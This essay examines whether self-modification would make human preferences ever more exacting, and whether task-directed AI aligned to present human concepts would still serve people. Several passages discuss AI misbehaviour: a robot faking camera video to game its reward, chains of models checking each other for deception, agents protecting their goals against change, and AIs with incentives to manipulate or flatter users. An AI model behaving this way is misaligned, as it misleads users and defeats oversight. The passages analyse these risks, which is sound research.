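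If all four are true, a person will follow what TristanTrim calls a "path or cone" through the space of possible preferences, from less articulate to more articulate ones. Presumably it is a path if each self has one favourite successor and a cone if several would be acceptable. Q Home's principle could then be true of people today without permanently limiting the complexity of human values, because one of the comprehensible things people care about might be becoming a mind that cares about arbitrarily complicated things.

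TristanTrim offered this as a worry rather than a proof, and granted that other people might not want such changes, but suspected that many already pursue them less deliberately. TristanTrim hoped that people would reach a state in which they wished to stay as they were, which would mean the last premise is false.

The premise about dissatisfaction is plausible for a first improvement but less so for the hundredth. People usually have particular complaints about their minds. A man who keeps forgetting names wants a better memory for names, and once he has it he may have nothing else to complain about. For the process to continue, each improvement has to leave some dissatisfaction or create more. Many improvements, such as faster reading, would also help people get what they want without changing their preferences. Still, the premise doesn't have to be true of everyone. If only one person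 in a thousand kept modifying themselves, that would be eight million people out of eight billion.

It is hard to deny that better minds can hold more articulate preferences, but they may use little of that capacity.

### Noticing more and demanding more

Preferences can become more articulate without becoming more exacting. A botanist who can distinguish fifty kinds of grass may enjoy a roadside verge that bores everyone else. Her preferences are more articulate than theirs, yet more outcomes please her. The argument's premises are about articulate preferences, so to reach the worrying conclusion that preferences would become more exacting, it needs a further assumption about how people respond to the differences they learn to notice.

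A small model shows how much depends on this. Suppose that the listener who improves her own hearing starts by noticing 10 features of a recording, and each round of self-modification doubles the number. She accepts a recording only if every feature is acceptable. If the features vary independently and a share p of each one's possible values is acceptable, then with N features

exactingness = −N log<sub>2</sub> p.

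The outcome depends on how her tolerance p changes as N grows. The last three columns give her exactingness in bits:

| Rounds | Features | Tolerance stays at one half | Tolerance widens to match | Each gain is half the last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 10 | 20 |
| 2 | 40 | 40 | 10 | 25 |
| 3 | 80 | 80 | 10 | 27.5 |
| 10 | 10,240 | 10,240 | 10 | 29.98 |

If she still accepts half the values of each feature after ten rounds, only one recording in 2<sup>10,240</sup> will satisfy her. If her tolerance widens enough to offset the added features, she will accept 99.93 per cent of the values of each, and one recording in 1,024 will satisfy her, as at the start. If each round adds half as many bits of exactingness as the one before, her total will approach 30 bits, or about one recording in a billion, but never exceed it.

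Her hearing is equally sharp in all three cases, so TristanTrim's premises fit each of them. The premises don't determine how her tolerance changes, and the evidence from wine drinkers and meditators suggests that this varies from person to person.

The model also makes her unusually strict, because one bad feature spoils a recording. Someone who lets strengths make up for weaknesses becomes more exacting much more slowly. Suppose each feature is good in half of all recordings, and this person wants at least six in ten of the features to be good. Her exactingness is then about 1.4 bits with 10 features, 2.0 bits with 20 and 2.9 bits with 40. When there are many features, each additional one adds only about 0.03 bits. If she wants at least half of them to be good, her exactingness stays below 1 bit however many she hears.

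Real features are also often correlated. If a violin that is flat on one note is usually flat on the next, a listener who notices both faults will reject only a few more recordings than a listener who notices just one.

A person who becomes more exacting may not be disappointed more often, either. The table counts every possible recording equally, but better minds would presumably also make better recordings. If recordings improved as fast as her standards rose, she would like the same share of what she actually heard.

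### Why a contented mind might still want to grow

Even people who are satisfied with their minds might run out of things to do with them. Yudkowsky discusses this in *Complex Novelty* (2008), one of a series of essays on what would make very long lives worth living. It begins with Peer, a character in Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City*, whose mind runs on a computer. Peer has studied the brain for 67 years, written more than 300 comic operas and contributed new results to mathematics. Now he carves table legs. He has made 162,329 of them and is perfectly happy because he has altered his mind to find the work fascinating, a prospect Yudkowsky finds horrifying.

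He argues that learning is fun but uses up fun. Solving a first Rubik's Cube teaches general ideas, such as a sequence of moves that swaps a few pieces and leaves the rest alone, so a second Cube is still a challenge but teaches much less. A smarter person learns the lessons faster and gets bored sooner. But greater intelligence also brings new problems within reach, and humans have far more ways to enjoy themselves than chimpanzees do.

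Yudkowsky therefore expects people in a well-designed future to keep growing. They would need larger minds just to connect everything a long life had taught them, and they would have to leave each level after exploring only a tiny part of it. He doubts that there is a largest possible mind.

Whether new insights would ever run out is a separate question. Yudkowsky mentions the busy beaver numbers, which give the longest time that a simple idealised computer with n internal states and blank starting memory can run before stopping. For one to four states, the numbers are 1, 6, 21 and 107 steps. For five, an online collaboration proved in 2024 that the number is 47,176,870. No single program can compute the whole sequence, so there may always be some new kind of behaviour to discover. Yudkowsky admits that the analogy is loose, and that few people would want to spend eternity studying slightly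 larger machines.

The wish for novelty can make a fixed mind's preferences more exacting over time. Suppose a person can tell apart a million kinds of day and never wants to repeat one. If their days came at random, the chance of ten years without a repeat would correspond to about 10 bits of exactingness, and the chance of a hundred years to about 970 bits. By planning their days, they could meet this standard for much longer than chance would allow. But after about 2,740 years they would run out of new kinds and have to lower their standards or learn to enjoy something new.

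Yudkowsky's *In Praise of Boredom* (2009) proposes that people's actual standard is a steady trickle of novelty at a middle level. People don't mind that breathing is repetitive, and few scientists tire of changing their beliefs to fit the evidence. But playing the same level of a video game for ever would be dull, even if the colours changed slightly each time. Yudkowsky thinks people value this kind of novelty for its own sake, although it evolved because exploring was useful. He adds that a mind able to edit itself could reasonably exempt some things from boredom. Otherwise, a chess player that could watch its own program at work might get bored on realising that it was doing the same thing in every game.

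His example of the colours has an odd consequence for TristanTrim's argument, which is that finer discrimination could make a lover of novelty easier to please. A mind that counted every new shade as a new experience would never get bored. Seeing what different things have in common has the opposite effect, because a thousand games then start to look like one. If self-modification made people stricter about novelty, the cause would probably be their ability to generalise rather than to notice small differences.

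Several readers doubted that most people share Yudkowsky's standard. One said that many people are happy to keep winning in the same way year after year, and suggested that they want new things mainly as signs of status. Another said that some people play the same racing game thousands of times with great pleasure, while others always need the latest adventure. A third noted that strawberries become appealing again after a six-month wait. Someone whose interest recovers like this can rotate among familiar pleasures, so they would not need to keep enlarging their mind to avoid boredom.

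*Fun Theory*, a reference page on the subject, mentions the objection that extreme intelligence would make every challenge known today boring. The reply is that people can try to find or create more complex ones. If so, very intelligent people could stay happy, but they would need increasingly complex challenges. Yudkowsky's account is thus the best support for TristanTrim's first premise, at least for people who share his taste for novelty.

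### Whether people would approve of their successors

A well-known argument about AI casts doubt on the premise that people would approve of selves with different preferences. *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), by the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro, argues that rational agents will usually protect their goals from change. It imagines an arsonist who alters a book-loving agent so that it enjoys burning books. Before the alteration, the agent can foresee that it would burn books, which is terrible by its present goals, so it has a strong reason to prevent the change. The argument assumes only that the agent uses its present goals to judge every option, including the option of having other goals, so it applies even if the agent isn't attached to its own character.

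*Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder*, part of an online supplement to a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, illustrates the same idea with an AI that wants to bake cheesecakes 300 metres tall. If the AI kept making bad predictions, it would try to improve them, because accurate predictions help with almost any goal. But it would have no reason to change its desire for giant cheesecakes, because it is more likely to bake them if it still wants to.

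The argument applies less strictly to people, who don't keep their ends and means neatly apart. Someone who drives to a shop only for the groceries may become fond of the road after a hundred trips. People have also come to care about the victims of slavery after first seeing no reason to, and stories and films have permanently changed what some people value. People sometimes even set out to acquire a value they don't yet have, as Callard's aspirants do, whereas an agent of Omohundro's kind would do this only if it served an existing goal.

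Better control over their own minds would also give people good tools for protecting their values, which they have never had. A mother could make sure that nothing ever weakened her love for her children, and somebody else might do the same for a religious faith or a political cause. The argument could therefore apply more strictly to people after a few rounds of self-modification than it does now, which is one way the process might stop.

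However, people can protect a goal and still change. A person whose deepest wish is to appreciate music ever more finely can keep that wish while the rest of their taste changes. If they also become less tolerant of faults, protecting their goal will make them more exacting. TristanTrim's worry is about changes like this, which serve people's present goals. Omohundro's argument rules out only changes that conflict with those goals.

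Approval at every step also doesn't guarantee that the first self would approve of the last. Suppose people accept any successor who keeps at least 90 per cent of their preferences, and each step replaces a tenth of the preferences at random. After ten steps, only about 35 per cent of the original preferences would be left, a change the first self would have refused to make all at once.

People could avoid this by giving their original self a veto over every later change. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, explains why such a veto might be a bad idea by asking how Americans in 1800 would have reacted to America in 2000. Some would have been glad that slavery had ended, but even most abolitionists would have recoiled from marriage between black and white people. If Americans in 1800 had held a veto, they would have prevented changes that most people now regard as moral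 progress.

Several of the essay's ideas about extrapolating humanity's wishes also apply to one person planning a series of changes. Yudkowsky uses "distance" for how hard it would be to explain a future wish to the present self. At a short distance, the person would readily agree once they heard it explained; at a medium distance, they would need a long education first; at a long distance, the wish would make no sense to them. He uses "spread" for how unpredictable the later wishes are. A long series of self-modifications would probably increase both.

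Yudkowsky proposes giving more weight to the warnings of our distant future selves than to their commands. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that those selves would attach enormous value to cheesecake, for reasons nobody today can understand. That would be a poor reason to fill everyone's life with cheesecake now, but a good reason not to destroy existing cheesecakes. Similarly, someone considering a change to their own mind could give a lot of weight to a prediction that they would regret it. Yudkowsky suspects that if people changed their minds routinely, they would treat such a prediction as they now treat the news that they are about to open the wrong box.

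Predicted contentment is much weaker evidence in favour of a change, because the change itself may produce the contentment. In Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City*, for example, Peer alters his own mind so that he loves making table legs, and he has no regrets about it.

### Where repeated changes could lead

TristanTrim hoped for a stable endpoint. *Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder* predicts that AI systems would probably reach one, a reflective equilibrium, if they modified themselves for long enough, because agents tend to endorse the goals they already have. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* allows for something similar in people. A person can ask what they would count as wisdom if they knew more, then ask what that wiser self would count as wisdom, and so on. Yudkowsky says this process can settle into a steady state, but he doesn't show that it must.

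People might also stop modifying themselves because they had no complaints left, or because further changes were not worth the trouble. But their preferences could already be very exacting by then. The listener, for example, could be content with her ear even if only one recording in a trillion pleased her.

Preferences could keep growing more exacting without a practical limit only if every change brought new dissatisfaction, tolerance did not widen enough to compensate, and people kept choosing future selves who were harder to please. People who rate possible selves by how satisfied they would be have a reason to avoid standards that nobody can meet. That reason doesn't apply to those who care more about how good their taste is, as Dworkin's Louis may have done, so they might continue.

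Self-modification could just as well simplify a person's preferences. Peer, who comes to love carving table legs, shows how easily someone who controls their own mind could learn to love something trivial. Yudkowsky remarks that Peer might as well have chosen noughts and crosses. One reader was less alarmed and asked why every pleasure has to be educational, since Peer could at least carve four legs and make a table. In the novel, a program that supervises Peer's mind gives him a new passion at random intervals, so, as another reader pointed out, his interest in table legs did not come from running out of better things to do. On this reading, his preferences keep changing without settling down or becoming more exacting.

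Some simplification would be less frivolous than this. People might decide on reflection that many of their tastes were accidents and not worth keeping. Omohundro also noted, as an exception to his own argument, that an agent whose goals take up a large share of its memory may delete the parts it doesn't expect to need, although this is risky because circumstances can change.

Finally, self-modification could lead different people to different values. In the debate over whether human values would become simpler on reflection, one defender of complex values realised that the outcome of unrestricted self-modification would depend heavily on its starting point. The defender would start by strengthening the safeguards against simpler values, while an opponent who saw little reason to keep such complexity would start by weakening them. The defender concluded that the outcome of this process is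 almost useless for defining what people really value. The opponent replied that people could diverge just by thinking, without altering their brains, if they began with different intuitions about how to settle conflicts between their intuitions.

Small accidents might matter too. *Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder* mentions people who trace their adult philosophy to a thought they had one day when they were about six. If something had prevented the thought that day, they doubt it would have come to them later or affected them as much.

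Whether differences of this kind grow or shrink depends on the rule for the changes. In the converging column of the table, each round halves the current exactingness and adds 15 bits. Two people who start at 9 and 11 bits will both be within half a bit of 30 after six rounds, and every other starting point also approaches 30. If each round instead squares the current figure and divides it by 10, demanding people choose ever larger increases and easygoing people choose reductions. Someone who starts at exactly 10 bits will never change, but after six rounds the person who starts at 9 will be down to about 0.01 and the one who starts at 11 will have reached about 4,460.

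Both rules are invented, and nobody knows which one real people would follow more closely. The self-reinforcing rule seems more likely if people use each change to strengthen the tendency that led them to it, as in the disagreement over safeguards. The converging rule seems more likely if being very demanding and being very easygoing both have drawbacks that people notice. Yudkowsky's advice to humanity for life after superhuman AI arrives was to "Take it sloooow." Changing slowly would help under either rule, because people would have more time to see where they are heading.

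### A physical limit

Physics guarantees that a mind of fixed size can't grow more complex for ever. In 1981 the physicist Jacob Bekenstein derived a limit on how much information an object can hold. If the object could hold more, somebody could drop it into a black hole and reduce the total disorder of the universe, contrary to the second law of thermodynamics. For an object that has energy E and fits inside a sphere of radius R,

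I ≤ 2πRE / (ħc ln 2),

where I is the information in bits, ħ is the reduced Planck constant and c is the speed of light. A brain has a mass of about 1.4 kilograms, which corresponds to an energy of mc<sup>2</sup>, and would fit inside a sphere with a radius of about 7 centimetres. The limit for such an object is about 2.5 × 10<sup>42</sup> bits.

For anyone whose mind stays that size, the description length of their values therefore has a fixed upper bound, however they modify themselves. Their preferences can also become more exacting only a finite number of times, because a brain-sized object has finitely many possible states. If every modification made the person more exacting, no state could recur, so they would eventually run out of states. Strictly speaking, then, TristanTrim's last premise is false for a mind of fixed size.

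But the limit is far too high to be useful. It is about 5 × 10<sup>27</sup> times the 5 × 10<sup>14</sup> bits that the strengths of the brain's synapses could hold, on the earlier estimate. At 10 bits a second, reading out a description as long as the limit allows would take more than 10<sup>23</sup> times the present age of the universe.

With exponential growth, a mind would go from the synapse estimate to the limit in 92 doublings, which would take less than a century at one doubling a year. After that, people could continue only by making their minds bigger. The limit is proportional to mass times radius, so doubling both would quadruple it. But if people can reach only a finite amount of matter, there would still be a largest possible mind, contrary to Yudkowsky's hope. Estimates based on similar reasoning put the limit for the whole observable universe at roughly 10<sup>122</sup> bits.

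These figures limit how long a description of someone's values can be. They don't directly limit exactingness, because a small mind can want a huge picture of the Mandelbrot set to be right in every pixel. How exacting a satisfiable preference can be depends on how many states the desired thing can have. An hour of stereo music at CD quality takes up about 5 billion bits. If every possible recording of that length counts equally, a listener's preference can't have more than 5 billion bits of exactingness unless she rejects them all. To demand more, she would have to care about something the recording leaves out.

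## Whether alignment to present human concepts would still work

If someone keeps altering her mind until she cares about things that nobody can comprehend today, an AI whose designers described only present human values might be useless to her or even harm her. When TristanTrim raised this worry, Q Home answered that designers need only some present human concepts, enough to define corrigibility and low impact. An AI built on those concepts would carry out limited tasks and leave people to decide what to care about.

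### Allowing paint and forbidding illusions

A low-impact AI completes its task while changing as little else as possible, but it is hard to say which changes should count. An AI that paints every car pink also makes people notice the color, and one that cures cancer also lowers the death rate. An AI that tried to cancel out all such consequences might blur people's eyesight, or kill as many patients as it had saved.

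Q Home proposes ranking variables by how easily people can comprehend and influence them, then using that ranking to decide which effects an AI is allowed to have. The AI is allowed to have effects that easy variables explain but, by default, not effects that only hard ones explain. For example, it can paint cars pink, because anyone can follow what happens to a spot of paint, but it can't steer individual water droplets through the air to create the illusion of pink cars. A pink car can change its owner's mood because she sees it, but not through a subliminal effect on her brain. The AI can also try to use as few drops of paint as possible, but it shouldn't try to minimise its effects on individual atoms.

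Q Home hopes the same ranking will stop an AI from cheating. In one example, a robot has to pile up stones, and its reward depends on what cameras show. It could collect stones, which involves easy variables, or fake the video, which involves much harder ones. A robot that sticks to the easy variables can't fake the video. If somebody else hacks the cameras, the robot can notice that real stones no longer affect its reward and report the problem. Some tasks, such as stealing stones from an enemy who has his own cameras, might require harder variables. People could then permit hacking in that one place.

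Q Home compares this to drawing a box around human values and telling the AI not to mess up the contents. The AI might not know which of the contents are the values, but it could still protect them by following rules such as not killing everyone, not seeking power and not interfering with human brains.

One problem is that how easily people comprehend something doesn't determine whether it harms them. The ranking alone would allow a locked door that imprisons someone, because anyone can understand it, and forbid a cancer drug that could save a life, because few people understand how it works. Q Home therefore also relies on rules against disempowering people, and on a check of whether a complicated change is necessary for something the person wants, such as staying alive. Q Home concedes that this check is probably hard and might require a new insight.

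TsviBT doubted that anyone could tell when an AI was using forbidden concepts, especially if the overseer couldn't use those concepts to recognise them. Q Home's answer depends on the special language proposed for the AI's concepts. Nobody has built that language, and Q Home presents the proposal as conceptually simple rather than practical.

### A request for a larger mind

Suppose the listener asks such an AI to enlarge her mind so that she can hold a whole symphony in her attention and hear how notes an hour apart relate.

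By default, the AI should treat this as forbidden interference. The change would work through individual neurons and their connections, which are hard to comprehend, and it would alter the brain machinery that the rules protect. Q Home also says that even if people invent technologies that affect them in complicated ways, such as drugs, an AI shouldn't necessarily build similar ones on its own. But the listener has asked for this change, so people might make an exception for her, like the exception for hacking the enemy's cameras.

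An exception still leaves the AI to choose how to make the change. Suppose a thousand alterations would each give her the ability she wants, but one would also make her impatient with her children, and another would make ordinary speech unpleasant. Telling the AI to disturb as little else as possible would require a way to measure disturbance inside her brain. Counting altered connections would be a poor measure, since one of them might matter more to her than a million others. The AI would have to know which of her traits she cares about, which it didn't need to know when it was leaving her brain alone.

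A cautious AI could refuse to modify her brain and instead offer her better headphones, a training course or an animation of the symphony's structure. She would experience these through her senses at her own pace and could stop at any time. This would be safe, but it might not give her what she asked for.

Suppose human surgeons enlarge her mind instead, and she comes to love patterns in the faint overtones of her recordings. When she asks the AI to free some storage space, it compresses the recordings by discarding sounds that people can't hear, much as the MP3 format does. She finds her collection ruined, although nothing of value has been lost by the standard of what present humans can comprehend. The AI has followed its rules, because it wasn't supposed to consider its effects on such fine details.

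Many of her protections would survive the operation. The AI still isn't allowed to kill her, and she can protect the things she newly values by describing them in old terms. It can understand "Leave these files exactly as they are" regardless of what she hears in them. Q Home made the same point about the random number generator. But such instructions help only with things she wants to keep. If she asks for a better performance, the AI has to know what she now means by "better", and its original concepts don't include that.

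The listener might then want to change herself further, and somebody would have to check the next change. Q Home suggests a series of AI models, each slightly more complex than the last. People check the simplest by hand, each model checks that the next one isn't deceiving it, and the last is at least as intelligent as a human. Q Home compares this to a chain of clones running from Einstein down to a village idiot, in which Einstein can't deceive the idiot because each clone can tell when the one above it is lying. But even the last model can't be arbitrarily smarter than people. After enough changes, the listener would have concepts that none of the models could represent.

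Designers could add more models as her mind grew, but every link in the chain would have to be sound. If each link independently had a 99 per cent chance of being sound, the chance that the whole chain was sound would be 61 per cent with 50 links and 37 per cent with 100.

TsviBT also asked how a simpler model could be used to evaluate the plans of a model containing information it lacked. Q Home replied that a method for matching a diamond with the right cloud of atoms would also make it possible to use the simpler model to check which plans would keep the diamond intact. This may work for things the listener valued before the operation. But if she acquired a value through the operation, the best match might be a similar older value, and checking plans against that one would miss whatever is new.

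### Harmful wishes and unfamiliar concepts

TristanTrim thought that a "task genie" might kill people or let them harm themselves with stupid wishes, and that only a superhuman AI that shared human values would be safe. Q Home replied that people could instruct a task-directed AI to protect them from being killed, brainwashed or disempowered, and that the AI wouldn't do any of these things to them before receiving the instruction.

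This reply covers harm that the AI might do to people, but not much of the harm that they might choose for themselves. Suppose the listener asks for hearing so sharp that she will never again enjoy a concert. An AI that grants her wish hasn't killed, brainwashed or disempowered her. It could first ask her to wait a month, or let her hear how an ordinary concert would sound to her new ears. But to know which requests call for a warning, it has to predict what she would regret, and it can't learn that by staying outside the box. Present language models might be able to predict regret over familiar mistakes, because people have written so much about it, but nobody has written about the regrets of an enlarged mind.

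TristanTrim also suspected that the approach might fail when people want a richer model of the world than they have. Sometimes an AI could help them through ordinary teaching. Q Home pictures everything that people can comprehend as a bubble in which ideas progress gradually from easy to hard, as they do at school, and an AI could lead a person through those ideas. But people may want to understand something outside the bubble, which the AI treats as noise, and its designers would have given it no reason to help them learn about it.

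TsviBT raises the more basic objection that human values must keep their meaning as an AI thinks new thoughts, and thinks it applies even to a corrigible AI. If people modify themselves, their ontology will change as well as the AI's. For example, the listener might one day run as an emulated brain, copy herself, and find that the two copies give the AI opposite orders. The instruction "obey the user", which was clear when she had one body, would then be unclear. "Get her consent" would also become unclear if she could edit herself until she agreed.

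The concepts that define a safe assistant may therefore need revising too. Q Home's reply that the principle only has to fit present values doesn't deal with this, because people might still be using the AI when their concepts change. Corrigibility does help, because "switch yourself off" should keep its meaning through many changes in people's minds. They could then stop the AI and rewrite its other instructions.

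### How an AI changes the values it serves

The AI would struggle to keep up with the listener, and it would also influence what she came to want. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) cites an experiment in which writing with an opinionated language model shifted people's views on policy. In another, short conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20 per cent on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. Many people would welcome the second result but worry about the first.

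Even an AI that only asked questions would have some influence on people's preferences. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews evidence that people partly construct their preferences when asked about them. For example, people view a medical treatment more favourably when they hear its survival rate than when they hear the equivalent death rate. People also tend to value an option more after choosing it, mostly when their original preference was weak or uncertain. The listener's preferences would probably be weakest just after an operation, when everything sounded unfamiliar, so the order in which the AI played recordings to her might affect which ones she came to love.

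*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes this feedback mathematically. At each step, a person is in some state of mind θ, which includes their beliefs, emotions and preferences. This state determines the reward R<sub>θ</sub> they assign to whatever the AI does. The AI's action then helps determine both what happens in the world and the person's next state of mind. The mathematics doesn't determine which state's reward should be used to evaluate the action.

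In their main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories, which would turn him into a believer. Bob originally rates each showing at −100 points, but as a believer he would rate it at +100. If the AI adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them, it loses 100 points on the first showing and gains 100 on each later one, so it comes out ahead from the third showing onwards. The original Bob would never want to see such material, even if he became a believer, whereas the believer would always want to see it, so no plan is best by both standards.

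Most readers will side with the original Bob. But Carroll and colleagues point out that a different story with the same mathematical structure can make the influence seem desirable. The same numbers could describe a man who hates exercise until an AI coaxes him into it. Telling good influence from bad therefore requires knowing more than how highly each version of the person rates the result.

Carroll and colleagues also prove a general result for a simple case in which one action irreversibly changes a person's preferences. If the average reward after the change would exceed the best average possible without it, an AI that adds up the person's ratings and plans far enough ahead will have an incentive to cause the change. Planning only one step ahead doesn't reliably solve the problem. A video recommender that plans this way might choose clickbait because it attracts attention now, while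 one that planned further ahead would avoid it because disappointed users lose trust.

Such incentives would usually work against the trend that TristanTrim feared, because an AI that maximises satisfaction has a reason to make people easier to please. Suppose it can find a recording that pleases the listener on 40 days out of 100. If it spent ten days persuading her to be content with anything, it would please her on the other 90, a gain of 50 days. The gain would grow as she became more exacting. If it could otherwise please her on only one day in 100, persuasion would add 89 days. An AI of this kind might keep human preferences simple by discouraging people from wanting more.

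### Which version of the person to serve

Designers who expect people to change have to decide whose judgement the AI should follow. They could fix its target at the values people have now, let it follow whatever people want at the time, limit it to changes people endorse beforehand, or realign it after each change. Carroll and colleagues compared eight rules, including versions of most of these, and found that each either risks rewarding influence that people don't want or is too cautious to be useful.

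#### Fixing the target at present values

Carroll and colleagues show that an AI with a fixed target can still have a reason to change people's preferences, even though doing so doesn't change the standard it has to meet. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy, but he would hate the life if he had it. An AI that served his original ambition would encourage him to become a poet and to remain one, however miserable he was. Similarly, if the listener's present wish is to have the finest possible ear, an AI with a fixed target might keep sharpening her hearing after she had begged it to stop.

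Tomašev and colleagues modelled another danger, which is that an AI fitted to someone's old values may hold the person back. In their model, circumstances change over time, so the values that work best for people change too. At each step, a person's values move a fraction w of the way towards the values that would now work best, and a fraction α of the way towards the AI's picture of the person. The AI's picture moves a fraction λ of the way towards the person's actual values. If the best values change steadily and other people have no influence, the person ends up behind them by

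(α + λ) / (λw) steps.

The simulations used w = 0.05, α = 0.1 and λ = 0.1 by default. With these settings, the person would be 40 steps behind, compared with 20 without an AI (α = 0). If the AI updated its picture of the person's values ten times more slowly, the lag would be 220 steps. If it copied those values afresh at every step, the lag would be 22 steps. If it never updated, the lag would grow without limit, because the person would complete only a third of each change.

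In one simulation of a sudden shock, people whose AI strongly influenced them stayed badly adapted but kept using it. The model assumes that people use an AI more when it represents them accurately, so they can keep using it even when both they and the AI are out of date.

Tomašev and colleagues derived these results from equations and simulations and did not test them on people. The AI in their model can influence people only by pulling them towards their past values, so we should expect a stronger pull to slow them down. They also assume that keeping up with circumstances is good, but the listener might be glad to be slowed down. Still, the model shows that how often an AI updates its picture of a person can matter as much as how strongly it influences them.

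#### Following what people want at the time

An AI that constantly updated its picture would avoid most of this lag. But if it maximised people's ratings over time, it would have the same incentives that led it to convert Bob. Letting people judge everything afterwards, as they do when they rate a chatbot's answer after reading it, can be worse, because by then the AI has helped shape the person judging. Carroll and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why chatbots trained on such ratings sometimes flatter or mislead people.

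A later version of *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that if alignment means only satisfying the preferences people express, an AI that shapes what people want until they are satisfied would count as aligned, just like one that respects their preferences. Kanwal and Tran want designers to control how an AI influences people's preferences over time, so that people endorse the changes on reflection and aren't manipulated. This seems like the right aim, but it needs some test of which changes people really endorse.

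#### Following only changes that people endorse

Carroll and colleagues propose a strict test of this kind. The AI may follow a plan only if every possible version of the person would rate it at least as highly as the AI doing nothing. In Bob's case, only doing nothing passes. The listener has many possible future selves, so the test would be even harder to pass. If each self independently had a 90 per cent chance of approving a plan, the chance that all of them approved would be 35 per cent for ten selves and about 0.5 per cent for fifty.

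A weaker test depends only on what she would have come to want without the AI's influence. This would stop an AI from taking credit for tastes it had planted. But if people can't enlarge their minds without AI, she would never have had an enlarged mind without that influence, so we would be judging an enlargement only by the standards of someone who had never had one.

The AI could also ask what she would want now if she were better informed. Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that this works when people change their minds because they have learned something. For example, if she would refuse the operation once she learned that it causes headaches, the AI should take that into account. But it doesn't settle cases in which her values themselves change, because a listener who comes to love Wagner after an operation isn't necessarily better informed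 than one who comes to hate him.

Giving weight to each of a person's past, present and future selves doesn't avoid the problem, because somebody has to choose the weights. If there were nine later selves and each counted as much as the present one, the present self would have only a tenth of the say in what happened to her. An AI that could influence which later selves came about could also influence the result.

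*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) argues that designers need to know why a preference has changed before they decide how an AI should respond. If the change is legitimate, designers could give it more weight in training. If the person's answers fluctuate, they should use methods that tolerate inconsistency. If the person hasn't formed a settled view, they should keep presenting new cases until the person does. On this approach, an AI shouldn't rebuild its model of the listener's preferences from what she says the day after an operation.

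#### Renewing alignment after each change

In the last design, the AI would stop after each operation, and the listener would tell it what she now wanted before it did anything else to her mind. This suits a corrigible AI, which is supposed to accept new instructions. But Carroll and colleagues warn that repeatedly updating the AI's instructions may not undo a bad change. If Bob already believes the conspiracy theories when somebody asks what he wants, he will ask to see more of them, and the updated AI would then act on the preferences the previous one had left him with.

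Someone other than the changed person therefore needs a say. Tan and colleagues suggest aligning AI systems with standards suited to their social role, which the people affected would negotiate, rather than with an individual's preferences. A good surgeon tells patients the truth and gets their consent, whatever their taste in music. Standards like these could stay fixed even if a person's tastes changed a great deal. But if some people enlarged their minds and others didn't, the two groups might disagree about what counts as an honest explanation or free consent, and would then have to renegotiate the standards.

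Renewal also takes time. At human dictation speed, she would need almost a year to explain an operation that added 100 million bits to the description of her values. An enlarged mind might communicate faster, and the AI could guess much of what she wanted, but it could guess less as she became less like the people whose writing it had learned from.

The costs of the four designs depend on whether people's preferences do become more exacting:

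| Design | If preferences grow more exacting | If they don't |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the target at present values | The AI treats what people now care about most as unimportant detail, and may hold them back. | It may serve them well for a long time, but any mistake in the original target stays. |
| Follow current values | The AI gains more and more by making people easier to please. | It still has some reason to influence them, as it did with Bob. |
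| Follow only changes endorsed beforehand | People have to approve changes that they can't yet understand, or do without them. | The AI refuses some harmless help, but people can understand most of what they approve. |
| Renew alignment at each stage | Each renewal takes longer, and fewer people can check it. | People spend time on checks that seldom find anything. |

If preferences stay roughly as exacting as they are now, Q Home's answer is reasonable, provided someone can make the ranking precise. A fixed set of present concepts could then keep a task-directed AI from doing serious harm, and people could correct its mistakes as they found them. If preferences grow more exacting, those concepts would still rule out the worst actions, but the AI would gradually become less helpful and more likely to damage things people had come to value.

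For the listener, combining these designs is probably safest. The AI would never propose changes to her mind, and it would help with one only if she endorsed it beforehand and surgeons could reverse it. After each operation, she would live with the result for a while before giving new instructions, and people who knew her well would say whether she still seemed to be herself. They could notice if she had stopped caring about her children, for example, even though they couldn't judge what she now heard in a symphony.
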